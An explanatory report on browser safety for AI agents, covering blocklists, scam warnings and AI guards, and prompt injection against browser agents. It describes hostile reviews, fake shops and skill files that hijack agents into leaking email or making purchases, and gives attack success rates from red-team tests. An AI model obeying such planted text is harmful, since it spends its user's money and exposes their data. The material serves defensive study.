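# Safe browsing and AI agents: what it would mean for an AI agent to make the web safe for ordinary users

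## How browsers keep websites apart, and how an AI agent browses

Safe browsing means protecting people from web pages that would steal from them, deceive them or infect their computers. For about twenty years, browsers have provided most of this protection by keeping websites apart from one another and warning people away from addresses previously found to be harmful. In 2025 and 2026 the large AI companies released browser agents, AI systems that read web pages and act on them (clicking, typing, moving from page to page) to carry out a user's request. An agentic browser is a web browser with such an agent built in or added. The agent often works in accounts where its user is already signed in, so a page that misleads the agent can do harm even if the user never looks at it.

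### Origins, sessions and the same-origin policy

A browser fetches files from other people's computers, called servers, and turns them into pages. The main file is markup, which is text with tags that mark each piece as a heading, a link, a button or a field to fill in. The browser builds a tree of elements from the markup, called the document object model (DOM), then runs any scripts (program code) that came with the page and draws the result on the screen. Most pages also include material from third parties, which supply advertisements, payment forms and booking widgets, among other things. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, and 66 of them on the median site among the top thousand. The site operator, the party that runs the website, does not always know who these third parties are, because they bring in further third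 parties.

A browser constantly runs code written by strangers, so it needs a rule about what that code may access. The rule is based on the origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. The scheme is the method of connecting, usually the encrypted "https". The host is the name of the site, and the port is a number, usually left out of the address, that identifies one service on the server. Two pages have the same origin only if all three match. If a bank's login site has a slightly different host name from its public site, the two sites have different origins even though the same company runs both.

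Signing in depends on cookies, because nothing in the protocol that carries web pages shows that two requests come from the same person. When a customer types the right password, the bank's server sends back a cookie, a small piece of data containing a long random code, and the browser attaches it to later requests to the bank. Until the code expires, the bank treats whoever presents it as the customer, an arrangement called a signed-in session. The customer doesn't have to type a password on every page, but anyone who could copy the cookie, or get the browser to use it on their behalf, could act as the customer.

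Suppose the customer has the bank open in one tab and a hostile site in another. Code from both runs in the same browser, which holds the bank's cookie. The same-origin policy protects the money. It is the browser rule that stops code from one origin reading or acting on another origin's content. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) use the same example to explain that the hostile site cannot read or change the bank's page or get at the bank's cookies. Even if the hostile site embeds the bank's page in a frame, the two pages cannot read each other unless they explicitly allow it. Site isolation adds further protection by running pages from different sites in separate processes, the operating system's compartments for running programs. If a bug lets hostile code get past the browser's own checks, the operating system still keeps it out of the memory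 that holds the bank's page.

The same-origin policy has gaps. It lets one site send requests to another, though the sender can't read the replies. A bank that obeyed every request with a valid cookie would therefore make payments that a hostile site had forged, so banks and browsers add further checks. The policy also doesn't protect a person who types a password into a hostile page by mistake; blocklists and warnings address that risk. Finally, an origin identifies a page but not who wrote each part of it. When a site includes a third party's script, whatever the script writes into the page counts as the site's own. Iqbal found that, on 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard attribution credits 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. A customer review that a shop stores and serves also has the shop's origin.

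Some of the browser's other protections assume that the user sees each page and performs each action. Browsers block pop-ups until the user clicks or types something, ask before letting a site use the camera or location, and show the site's origin in the address bar. When an agent operates the browser, the user might not see the pages or perform the actions.

### The loop of a browser agent

A browser agent consists of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, and a harness, the ordinary program code around it. The model controls the browser only through the harness. It receives a view of the page and returns text that names an action. The harness carries out the action and sends the model a new view of the page. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

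The harness can show the model a page as text or as a screenshot, and some agents use both. To produce the text, the harness draws on the DOM and the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers prepare for screen readers, and gives each element an identifier. The model then replies with an instruction such as "click element 1582". When the model gets a screenshot, it replies with the coordinates where the harness should click or type.

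Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy a pair of earbuds. The model first receives a view of a shop's home page and types the product's name into the search box. The next view lists the results, and the model opens one. On the product page, which shows the price, description and reviews, it clicks the button that adds the earbuds to the basket. Delivery and payment take several more rounds. In every round, the model chooses its next action based on the user's request, some record of the steps so far and the latest view of the page.

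The text or screenshot that an AI agent receives leaves out much of the information the browser has about a page. The browser tracks the origin of every frame, and it lets a link navigate and a form submit its fields, while a heading can do neither, whatever its wording. Iqbal observes that in a textual view, a third party's advertisement and the shop's own checkout button "are both just text". A screenshot loses the distinction too, so the model cannot reliably tell whose words it is reading.

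The same-origin policy does not make up for this either, because it restricts the code of websites, and an agent acts from the user's side of the browser. A person can read one tab and type what they read into another, and an agent that operates the browser as a person does can do the same unless its designers restrict it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that these restrictions vary widely across seven agentic browsers.

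### Product forms and names in December 2026

A browser agent is either built into the browser, added to it as an extension, or run on a remote computer. For safety, the main difference is the authority the agent starts with, meaning what it can do in the user's name through signed-in accounts, saved cards and stored passwords.

An agent built into the browser runs where the user's cookies are already stored. An extension, an add-on to an existing browser, can have the same access. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes an agent that clicks, types and fills out forms "using your existing logins". A remote agent starts with less access. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the model worked on "its own computer", in the words of OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), and prompted the user to log in when a task required it. Such an agent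 gains access gradually, as the user signs in on the remote machine or connects an email account, and it may end up with as much as the other two kinds.

The products have changed names and shapes quickly, and anyone who reads tests from early 2026 will meet some that have since gone.

Google's agent is part of Gemini in Chrome, an assistant that summarises the open page and answers questions about it. Its auto browse function acts on pages. Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, reported the assistant's arrival on Android phones across the US in August 2026, with auto browse for subscribers to the two more expensive AI plans, Pro and Ultra. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reported that Google extended auto browse to that plan in early December, but only in the US and India. Google sells AI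 Plus in more than 160 countries and territories. A Google vice-president said the agent had filled out a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter.

Microsoft added multi-step actions to its Edge browser in October 2025 under the name Copilot Mode, and has since dropped the name but kept the functions. In May 2026 it made reasoning across several tabs and the use of browsing history part of the ordinary browser (Jungco, 2026, *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools*). In the business edition, an agent called Copilot Cowork can now visit websites and act across several pages. It requires a paid licence, and Microsoft charges by use (快科技, 2026, *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入*).

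Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, is a whole browser built around an agent. At the end of November 2026, it faced a class action over whether its setting for access to browsing history works (Chen, 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*).

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's equivalent, appeared in October 2025, and OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as its closing date. According to Stan's *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026), its functions moved to the ChatGPT desktop app, which gained a built-in browser that can log into accounts, and to a separate cloud browser on OpenAI's servers. MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) also lists a Chrome extension, so Atlas has successors in all three forms.

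Anthropic's extension began as Claude for Chrome, in a pilot with 1,000 subscribers. Now called Claude in Chrome, it is open to every paid plan, and its side panel has become a session of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks. In August 2026 Anthropic also gave Cowork its own browser inside the desktop app. According to *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*, it opens beside the user's work and shares nothing from the user's own browser unless the user chooses to. The built-in browser runs on the user's machine but, like a remote agent, starts without the user's logged-in sessions.

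OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents that browse the web, among other things. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reported the launch of Dots at the end of September. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* quotes a security expert who says such assistants have access to email, orders and bills. The article also points out that the more access users give these agents, the more the agents can do.

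Usage figures for browser agents are hard to find. The extension tracker ExtScope put the Claude extension at about 11 million users in July 2026. Installs are a rough measure of use, since some people try an extension once and never use it again. Still, the number is large enough that browser agents are no longer just a tool for specialists, and an attacker who writes text aimed at them has many potential targets.

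### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that an AI model takes as an instruction even though its user never gave it. This can happen because the model receives both the user's request and the page as material to interpret, and has to work out which words are instructions and which are only content to read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner likewise describe the fault as the agent misinterpreting data as additional instructions. A hijack is a successful injection, in which the agent does something that the attacker's text calls for and the user did not request.

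This attack resembles cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into a page that other people will open, for example by posting it as a comment, and the script runs with that page's authority. Sites defend against this by sanitising what users submit, which means removing anything a browser would execute. Sanitising leaves a plain English sentence in place because it contains no code, but an agent that reads the sentence can be led to take the actions that sanitising prevents scripts from taking. Even text hidden from people can reach the model. The risk therefore comes from all untrusted content, which is anything on a page that neither the user nor a party the user trusts has vouched for, such as reviews and advertisements.

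The general problem has an older name in computer science, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its owner's authority for someone else. In the textbook case, a compiler (a program that translates code) has permission to write to its operator's billing records. A customer without that permission names the billing file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites it. Nobody broke the permission system, since the compiler was allowed to write to that file. But the compiler had no way to distinguish what it could do for its operator from what it should do for a customer.

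Iqbal applies the term to browser agents. A review on a shop's page cannot send an email by itself, but an agent that has access to the user's inbox and is misled by the review can send one with the user's authority. Attackers need the agent only for what their own content cannot do, so the harm grows with the accounts the agent can reach. Injected instructions can confuse a deputy, but so can an ordinary lie about who runs a shop, which contains no instruction for a filter to detect.

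### One purchase and four ways for it to go wrong

A single errand can test every notion of safety that follows. A user has signed in to an email account and an online shop, and has saved a payment card both with the shop and in the browser. The user asks a browser agent to buy a particular pair of earbuds for under £80. If all goes well, the right earbuds arrive, the shop charges less than £80, and the agent doesn't buy anything else or share anything private.

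In variant A the shop is honest, but one of the product's reviews contains instructions aimed at the agent. The reviewer may want something from the user's inbox, or a different item in the basket. If the agent complies, it has been hijacked. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because the review comes from the shop's own server and contains no script. A person who read the same review would probably find it odd and scroll on.

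In variant B, the agent follows a search result or an advertisement to a fake shop that imitates a real retailer. The fake shop's address gives it a different origin from the real one, so the browser doesn't send it the real shop's cookie. But the agent can still fill in the card details saved in the browser, along with the user's name and home address. An ordinary page with a product, a price and a checkout can deceive the agent without any text addressed to an AI, just as such pages deceive people.

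In variant C, the agent is at the real shop, with the right earbuds at the right price, but the shop has already ticked a checkout box that adds a subscription. If the agent leaves the box ticked and pays, it buys the earbuds the user asked for at under £80, but also commits the user to a monthly charge. No outsider has interfered and the page works as the shop intended, so whether the agent has failed depends on what it owes its user beyond the wording of the request.

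In variant D nobody misbehaves, but the agent orders the wrong model, perhaps last year's version, which has nearly the same name and costs £74. Even a browser agent that could resist every hostile page could make this mistake. The order is a consequential action, meaning one with effects outside the browser that are hard to undo, and the user may not notice the mistake until the parcel arrives.

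## Safe browsing for a person: blocklists, warnings and AI guards

The oldest definition of safe browsing is that no page known to be dangerous reaches a person without a warning. A browser can meet this standard even if someone loses their savings to a page that nobody has reported, or clicks past a warning and types in their password.

### How blocklists work

The best-known blocklist is Google Safe Browsing. Google began work on it in 2005 to stop phishing, in which a page imitates a bank or other trusted organisation to collect passwords and card numbers. It now also covers malware (harmful software), and Safari and Firefox use it as well as Google's Chrome. Schechter (2019) reported in *New Chrome Protections from Deception* that it reached more than 4 billion devices.

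Google's automated systems search the web for harmful pages and add their addresses to its blocklist. The simplest way to check pages against the list is for the browser to send Google every address a person visits. Early versions required full addresses, so Google could have logged people's browsing. A later method keeps most of that information on the device.

The browser first converts the address to a standard form, because the same address can take several forms, for example with capital letters or encoded characters. It also derives shorter addresses, such as those of the folder and the whole site, so that one entry on the list can cover a site with thousands of pages.

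Next, the browser runs each of these addresses through a hash function, a formula that turns text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same address always gives the same number, but the number does not reveal the address. The browser looks for only the beginning of the number, usually the first 32 of its 256 binary digits, in a list on the device. If there is no match, the page opens and the browser sends nothing to Google.

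A match does not prove that the page is dangerous, because many addresses share each shortened hash. Thirty-two binary digits allow about 4.3 billion values, and the web has far more addresses than that. If the list had a million entries (an invented figure), about one harmless address in 4,300 would match one of them by chance. The browser therefore sends the shortened hash to Google, which returns every full hash on its list that begins with it. The browser shows a red warning page only if one of these is identical to the full hash of the address.

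This method's weakness is that the local list can be out of date. Chrome refreshed its copy about every 30 minutes, and Google (2020) admitted that some phishing sites switched domains quickly enough to avoid detection between updates. In March 2024, Google moved the check in Chrome's default mode, Standard Protection, to a constantly updated list on its servers. Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* describes the aim as catching harmful pages that exist for less than ten minutes. Chrome encrypts the shortened hashes and sends them to a privacy server, which forwards them to Safe Browsing without identifying the user.

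Microsoft's equivalent is SmartScreen, which began as the Phishing Filter in Internet Explorer 7 and is now part of Edge and Windows. In Internet Explorer 8, the browser kept a local list of popular legitimate sites, rather than a blocklist like Google's, and sent Microsoft the full address of any site not on the list. This check doesn't depend on how recently a local blocklist was updated, but it tells Microsoft much more about which sites people visit. SmartScreen also rates downloaded programs by reputation. New programs from small developers set off warnings because few people have downloaded them, and the warnings then discourage others from doing so.

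### What blocklists miss

A blocklist contains only pages that someone has already found. Real-time checks let Chrome warn about a page sooner after Google finds it, but they don't shorten the time Google takes to find it. The first victims of a new page arrive during that time.

Attackers exploit the delay by using each address only briefly. LayerX, a company that sells browser protection, says that a small change to an address can defeat a blocklist, and that ready-made phishing kits now rotate addresses so fast that a page has often moved before anyone flags it. New addresses are also easy to produce in bulk. *FBI And Google Crush AI Scam Ring Behind 1.59 Million Phishing URLs* (Sweezy, 2026) describes a single operation with that many addresses.

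Other phishing sites can evade blocklists by showing a harmless page to the crawlers that compile them, and the fake login form only to people who follow a link in a text message. Some sites use an address that differs from a familiar one by a character or two. Chrome added a separate warning for these lookalikes in 2019, because a resemblance to a famous address is suspicious even if nobody has reported the site.

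Google's list at first covered phishing in the narrow sense. Schechter and Lutz (2015), in *Safe Browsing protection from even more deceptive attacks*, announced that it would also cover social engineering, meaning content that tricks people into doing things they did not intend or want to do. A recent example is the ClickFix scam, in which a page shows a fake error and tells the visitor to "fix" it by copying a command and running it on their computer. The command downloads malware outside the browser and so, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes*, avoids the checks that Chrome and Safe Browsing make on downloads.

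### Whether people heed warnings

Even a perfect list protects people only if they stop when they see the warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that the great majority of phishing and malware warnings did stop people. The study used records of more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. People went past 9.1% of phishing warnings in Firefox and 18.0% in Chrome. For malware warnings, the figures were 7.2% in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome. Security researchers had long assumed that most people don't stop at warnings, largely because of small laboratory studies.

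Users ignored warnings about faulty encryption certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity, much more often. They clicked through 70.2% of these warnings in Chrome and 33.0% in Firefox. The gap suggests that design matters. But certificate errors usually come from a careless site operator rather than an attack, so people who have seen many of these warnings on harmless sites have some reason to ignore the next one.

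Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, later surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment a warning appeared. They found many reasons for continuing past a warning or turning back, mostly tied to the situation, such as whether the person already knew the site. They did not find one dominant failure such as habituation, the tendency to stop noticing a warning after seeing it often. That is mildly encouraging, although it also means no single redesign will fix the remaining cases.

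In October 2026 Google introduced a second kind of warning, which will test these findings. Chrome now separates "dangerous" sites, where Google has high confidence in its verdict, from "suspicious" ones, which only resemble known malicious sites (Rijo, *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, 2026). The new warnings appear only in Enhanced Protection, an optional mode that sends Google more data and that more than a billion people had switched on by 2025. Dangerous sites still bring up the red page. For suspicious ones, Chrome shows a pop-up over the dimmed but still visible site, with buttons to continue or mark the site as safe (Pixel Magazine, *Chrome passa a avisar antes de entrares em sites suspeitos*, 2026).

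Google chose the softer design so that it could warn people about pages it previously left alone because the evidence was too weak for a red screen. More of these warnings will be wrong, and the history of certificate warnings suggests that people will click through them more often. Google hopes that the different look will stop this habit from spreading to the red page. This is plausible, but the click-through rates for both kinds of warning over the next year or two would settle it.

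### Who decides that a site is dangerous

A warning can cut an honest business off from its customers, so site operators have long disputed who has the right to issue one. John Palfrey and Jonathan Zittrain founded StopBadware at Harvard's Berkman Center in 2006, and the project tried to give site operators somewhere to appeal other than the browser companies. It became an independent non-profit in 2010.

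StopBadware based its definition of badware on consent. Its first guidelines counted a program as badware if it acted deceptively or irreversibly, or if it did something objectionable without first telling the user plainly and getting their agreement. Badware is a broader category than malware because it includes programs that damage nothing but override what their users wanted.

Google's warning pages linked to StopBadware, where operators of listed sites could request an independent review. Many people thought StopBadware compiled the list, although Google's own systems did. The confusion peaked one Saturday morning in early 2009, when Google spent about an hour labelling every site on the internet as potentially harmful. Google blamed StopBadware before admitting that the mistake was its own.

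Sites that had no malware of their own but had shown an infected advertisement were a harder case. The warning was correct for visitors, since the page could have infected their computers. The site's operator saw it as accusing the wrong party, and had to open an account with Google's service for site owners and then wait several days for removal. Both views were reasonable, since a blocklist entry, like an origin, doesn't show who wrote each part of a page.

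StopBadware dissolved in 2020, and Chrome's suspicious-site warnings have reopened the dispute it was meant to settle. Rijo notes that Google's announcement does not list the deceptive patterns that trigger the new warning or explain how site operators would learn of a verdict and contest it. A legitimate sales page with a countdown timer, or with a download button that resembles an operating system message, shares some surface features with a scam. Visitors can disagree by clicking "mark as safe", but that does little for an operator whose visitors have already left. I think this is a real drawback of acting on weaker evidence.

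### AI guards

A guard is an AI model that warns or blocks while a person browses. It judges a page by its appearance and apparent purpose, so it can catch a scam at an address nobody has reported.

Chrome used a simple form of this before language models. In Enhanced Protection mode, the browser ran basic checks on each page and sent a small set of visual features from suspicious pages to Google's servers, where an image-recognition system looked for signs of phishing (Google, 2022).

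In May 2025 Google added Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on the user's own computer, to Chrome's scam protection. Its first target was the tech support scam, in which a page imitates a virus alert, often filling the whole screen, to persuade the visitor to pay for a repair or hand over remote control. When a page behaves in ways typical of these scams, the model reads it and extracts signals such as its apparent purpose, and Chrome sends those signals to Safe Browsing for the final verdict (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025, *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*).

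Microsoft Edge has a similar guard, the scareware blocker. It uses a machine-learning model on the device to recognise full-screen tech support scams before SmartScreen has listed them. Microsoft released a preview in January 2025, and by late 2025 the blocker was on by default on most Windows and Mac computers. Edge later added an optional sensor that immediately reports a newly detected scam to SmartScreen, which can then block it for other users.

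Google has since moved its guard from the device to its own servers. Pogorelec reports that from October 2026 a Gemini model there checks pages for Enhanced Protection users, and that it also looks for fake antivirus alerts and fake browser updates. The model assesses which brand the page represents, what the page is meant to get the visitor to do, and how likely it is to be a scam. Safe Browsing combines this assessment with other evidence, such as the domain's reputation. A server can run a larger model than most people's computers can, but the text of the page then has to leave the device.

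Little published evidence shows how accurate these guards are. In 2025, Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* described Enhanced Protection users as "twice as safe" as those with Standard Protection. By October 2026, the claim had risen to ten times. Pogorelec reports that the newer figure is based on the average number of warnings users saw in each mode. This measures how often the guard issues warnings, so a guard that raised many false alarms would score well. People who choose the stricter mode may also visit different sites from those who don't.

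LayerX reports that its own guard detected 98% of phishing pages, but it tested the guard only on phishing pages. A program that blocked every page would have scored 100% on that test, so judging a guard also requires knowing how often it flags legitimate pages.

### Why a good detector can still be wrong most of the time

False alarms matter so much because malicious pages are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that people open 1,000,000 pages, 100 of them malicious, and that a guard catches 99% of the malicious pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones. It would flag 99 malicious pages and about 1,000 safe ones, so only about 9% of its roughly 1,099 warnings would be correct.

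Catching the last malicious page would barely change the share of warnings that are right. To make half of them right, the guard would have to cut its false alarms tenfold, to about 100, or one for every 10,000 legitimate pages.

A person who views 50 pages a day would take about 55 years to view a million. They would see a false alarm about every three weeks and a correct warning about twice a year. Most people would tolerate that, but after ten false alarms they might well ignore the next warning.

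One remedy is to select suspicious pages with a check that takes less computation, then run the guard only on those. Suppose the first check selects 1,000 of the million pages, including 90 of the 100 malicious ones. If the guard is as accurate on these as before, it catches 89 and wrongly flags about one honest page, so nearly every warning is right. The other ten malicious pages never reach the guard. The honest pages that remain would be the ones that most resemble scams, so the guard would make more mistakes on them than this calculation assumes. Still, the calculation shows why Chrome ran the model in 2025 only after it detected suspicious behaviour, and why it sends page text to the servers only when a site already shows strong signs of a scam.

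### What the protection costs in privacy

The shortened hashes of the older system reveal little about one visit, but a company that receives several of them from the same internet address may be able to work out which site a person is using. Apple responded in 2021 by passing these requests through its own server on iPhones, which hides the user's internet address from Google. Chrome's privacy server has the same purpose.

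AI guards need much more data than a hash. Chrome can now send Google the text of a page and, to detect ClickFix scams, a command that the user has copied. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, calls the protection both better and more intrusive. According to Pogorelec, Chrome removes personal information from the copied command, and Google does not log or retain the page text or use it to train models. Google explains on its help pages that Enhanced Protection also links data across a signed-in user's Google account, so phishing attempts in their Gmail can lead to stricter checks in Chrome. Users cannot check most of this themselves, because the processing happens on Google's servers.

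Running the model on the user's device avoids part of the problem. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes a project by Google DeepMind and Singapore's government technology agency that uses small models to detect scams in private chats without sending data to the cloud. People are likely to care more about this privacy for messages from family and friends than for the text of a public web page.

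Local models also have drawbacks. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* reports that Chrome installs a 4.27-gigabyte model on suitable desktop computers without asking, and that any website with an encrypted connection can then run it without the user's consent. TrendAI sells security software and so has an interest in such findings, but the complaint is fair, because websites can use the same model that could protect people from them.

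### Phishing tests of agentic browsers

In the most widely repeated test of how well browsers stop phishing, several of those with the most AI in them did worse than others. The test came from LayerX and had two parts.

In the first part, LayerX took 100 recently reported phishing pages from public collections such as OpenPhish and PhishTank, opened them in five browsers, and recorded which pages each browser blocked. In October 2025 it ran what it described as the same test on ChatGPT Atlas, with 103 attacks.

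| Browser | Pages blocked |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 54 of 100 |
| Google Chrome | 47 of 100 |
| Dia | 46 of 100 |
| Comet | 7 of 100 |
| Genspark | 7 of 100 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 6 of 103 |

The report on Atlas compares it with Chrome at 47% and Edge at 53%. These figures are so close to the earlier results that LayerX seems to have reused them rather than tested all three browsers side by side. Phishing pages come and go within hours, so testing browsers on different pages at different times gives a weaker comparison than testing them simultaneously. The gap between Atlas at 6% and Chrome at 47% is still far too large to be due to chance, though chance could explain the gap between Chrome and Edge on a sample of 100.

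Atlas did badly in LayerX's test, letting through 94% of phishing pages, compared with 53% for Chrome and 47% for Edge. By that measure, its users were exposed to about 78% more phishing pages than Chrome users and twice as many as Edge users. LayerX's headline that Atlas users were up to 90% more vulnerable is incorrect, because Atlas blocked nearly 90% fewer pages than Chrome or Edge, which is different from letting 90% more through.

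The cause was probably a missing blocklist, which a developer can add. Dia gave the same verdict as Chrome on 97% of the pages, which suggests that its makers had connected it to Google's blocklist. Comet and Genspark never showed the red warning page, and the few pages they stopped had faulty encryption certificates. LayerX concluded that neither browser used Google's list, although Comet's settings page showed Safe Browsing as switched on. The results therefore don't show how an AI agent would behave on a phishing page.

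LayerX sells a browser add-on that competes with these built-in protections, and the same report advertises it. A similar test by NSS Labs in 2010 found that Internet Explorer 9 blocked 99% of malware downloads and that Chrome, Firefox and Safari blocked 13%. Rival browser makers objected that NSS Labs had not disclosed which web addresses it used. Atlas has since closed, and its 6% may not apply to the browser in the ChatGPT desktop app, which needs its own test.

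Chrome's result may matter more to most people than the one for Atlas. If the browser stops about half of newly reported phishing pages, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a page is safe. Suppose someone receives 200 unexpected messages about undelivered parcels, and half of the links lead to phishing pages (again an invented figure). A browser that blocks 47% of the phishing pages lets through 53 of them, along with the 100 legitimate pages. More than a third of the links that open without a warning are therefore malicious. Someone who relies on the guard and no longer checks the address when no warning appears may be worse off in this situation than someone who never had a guard and stayed wary.

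### The earbuds purchase under this definition

Blocklists and guards deal mainly with the fake shop, variant B of the earbuds purchase. If somebody has reported the shop, the browser can block it, and if not, a guard may notice that it imitates a real retailer. These checks can also protect a browser agent if the browser runs them while the agent is working, as Chrome does according to Parker (2025) in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. A fake shop that opened this morning and looks like any other small retailer may still get past both.

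In variant A the shop is honest and only one review is hostile. Blocklisting the whole shop would raise the same dispute as infected advertisements did. A guard designed to detect scams aimed at people won't necessarily detect text aimed at an AI agent, which requires a different kind of detector.

In variant C, the shop has already ticked the subscription box. This would have interested StopBadware, whose first guidelines required the user's active consent. But Safe Browsing and SmartScreen check for phishing, malware and outright scams, so they wouldn't flag a well-known retailer for an unfair checkout page. In variant D, the agent orders last year's earbuds from a real shop with an accurate product page, so a browser has nothing to warn about.

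## An agent that hostile pages cannot hijack

Under this definition, a browser agent is safe if it keeps to its user's request whatever text a page contains. A blocklist protects people by keeping them off dangerous pages, but an agent that met this standard could read a hostile page safely. Nobody can test an agent on every text an attacker might write, so developers attack it many times and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

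### How testers measure resistance

A tester gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox, in a copy of a website or an email account. The tester plants hostile text where the agent will read it and chooses a goal for the attacker, such as having a private message sent to an outside address. After the agent has run, a program checks whether the message was sent. The tester also chooses how many attempts the attacker gets at each scenario (a combination of task, page and goal).

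Anthropic published the results of such a test in September 2026, in the system card (the safety report that comes with a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1. The test had 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always came across the attack. With the product's usual safeguards switched off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded (2.64%). All 29 came from ten scenarios, so an attacker with ten tries succeeded in 9% of scenarios.

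The successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were concentrated in ten of the 110 scenarios. It resisted every attempt in the other 100, but about three in ten attempts succeeded in those ten, so an attacker who finds one of them has much better odds than the overall rate of 2.64%. If every attempt had independently had a 2.64% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would have been 1 − (1 − 0.0264)^10, or about 23%, and about 26 scenarios would have had a successful attack.

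An attack can become much more likely to succeed when it is repeated. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, reported that a single attempt on a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6%.

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate should be reported with a measure of how well the agent performs ordinary tasks. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) found that OpenAI's older GPT-4o completed none of the study's multi-step tasks even without an attack, because it kept clicking the same spot. Its resistance to attacks on those tasks was therefore little evidence of safety.

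### Why rates from different tests can't be compared

The results for one model, Claude Sonnet 5, depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's September card gives its rates on the browser test and on a coding test by Gray Swan, a security company. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the model with injections they had found on live websites. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes Comet.

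| Test of Claude Sonnet 5, without added safeguards | Source of the attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser | Developed against an older model, 10 attempts per scenario | 0.28% of attempts |
| Chen and colleagues, browser | Copied from live websites, one attempt per task | 2.05% of tasks |
| Gray Swan, coding | Written by a trained AI attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 19.47% of attempts |
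| Chen and colleagues, browser | Revised after each failure, up to 64 attempts per task | 30.66% of tasks |

The highest rate is about a hundred times the lowest, but none of them is a mistake. The tests differ in who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attacker had, and whether the rate counts attempts or tasks. They can also differ in what counts as success, since some testers require the attacker to achieve the whole goal and others count any sign that the agent followed the planted text.

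A test can change while keeping the same name. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Gray Swan's coding attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. In September the figure was 2.68% for the same model and number of scenarios, probably because Anthropic had started to include requests that one of its filters passes to an older model. Success rates are therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same version of the same test.

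### Training models to put the user first

The most direct defence is to train the model to rank its user's instructions above anything it reads on a page. Developers give the model many tasks in which a page contains a planted instruction, and adjust it to be more likely to finish the user's task and less likely to follow the planted instruction. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models.

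The ranking can't be absolute, because an agent has to follow some instructions on web pages. A checkout page may require a postcode before it shows delivery dates, and an agent that ignored that instruction couldn't complete the purchase. The model has to learn which instructions help with the user's task, and it may misjudge an attack that differs from its training examples.

Saban's benchmark, released in June 2026, indicates how far this training has come. It consists of 793 agent runs on eight mock websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service. Saban wrote 56 attack templates by hand. Some imitated techniques from earlier papers, which had reported success rates of 42% to 98%, mostly on older models. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, none of 140 attacks on multi-step tasks succeeded.

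Saban also changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even when its system prompt told it to follow any notice it saw on a page. Its resistance to at least these attacks must therefore come from training.

Only 158 of the 793 episodes used the two newer models, so the evidence is thinner than it looks from the total. Saban also excluded a banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment. Two attacks had worked on that task. Zero successes in 140 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6% at 95% confidence.

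The same two models resisted attacks far less well when coding. Saban hid hand-written attacks in skill files, the documents a coding agent loads to learn how to do a job. The most effective method succeeded in 40 of 40 attempts against Sonnet 4.6, and another succeeded in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models for the browser in particular, because attackers and researchers have concentrated on it. This is probably right, although skill files are meant to give instructions, so obeying one is more reasonable than obeying a product review.

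### Marking untrusted text

Developers can also mark text that comes from outside. The harness puts markers around a page's content or alters it in a recognisable way, and developers state in the system prompt that marked text is not an instruction. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it among Microsoft's defences. A related method, StruQ, goes further by training the model to receive instructions and data through two separate channels.

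Marking requires no judgement about whether a page is hostile, so a new kind of attack doesn't automatically defeat it. But the markers only label the text, and the model can still act on it. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the inability to tell data from instructions as a fundamental limitation of language models. Saban's results suggest that recent models do better than this in practice, but they have learned to make the distinction only usually, and nothing in their design enforces it.

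Markers are also coarse. If the harness marks a shop's entire page as untrusted, the hostile review and the shop's real checkout button get the same mark, and the model again has to work out which to act on.

### Training an AI to find the attacks

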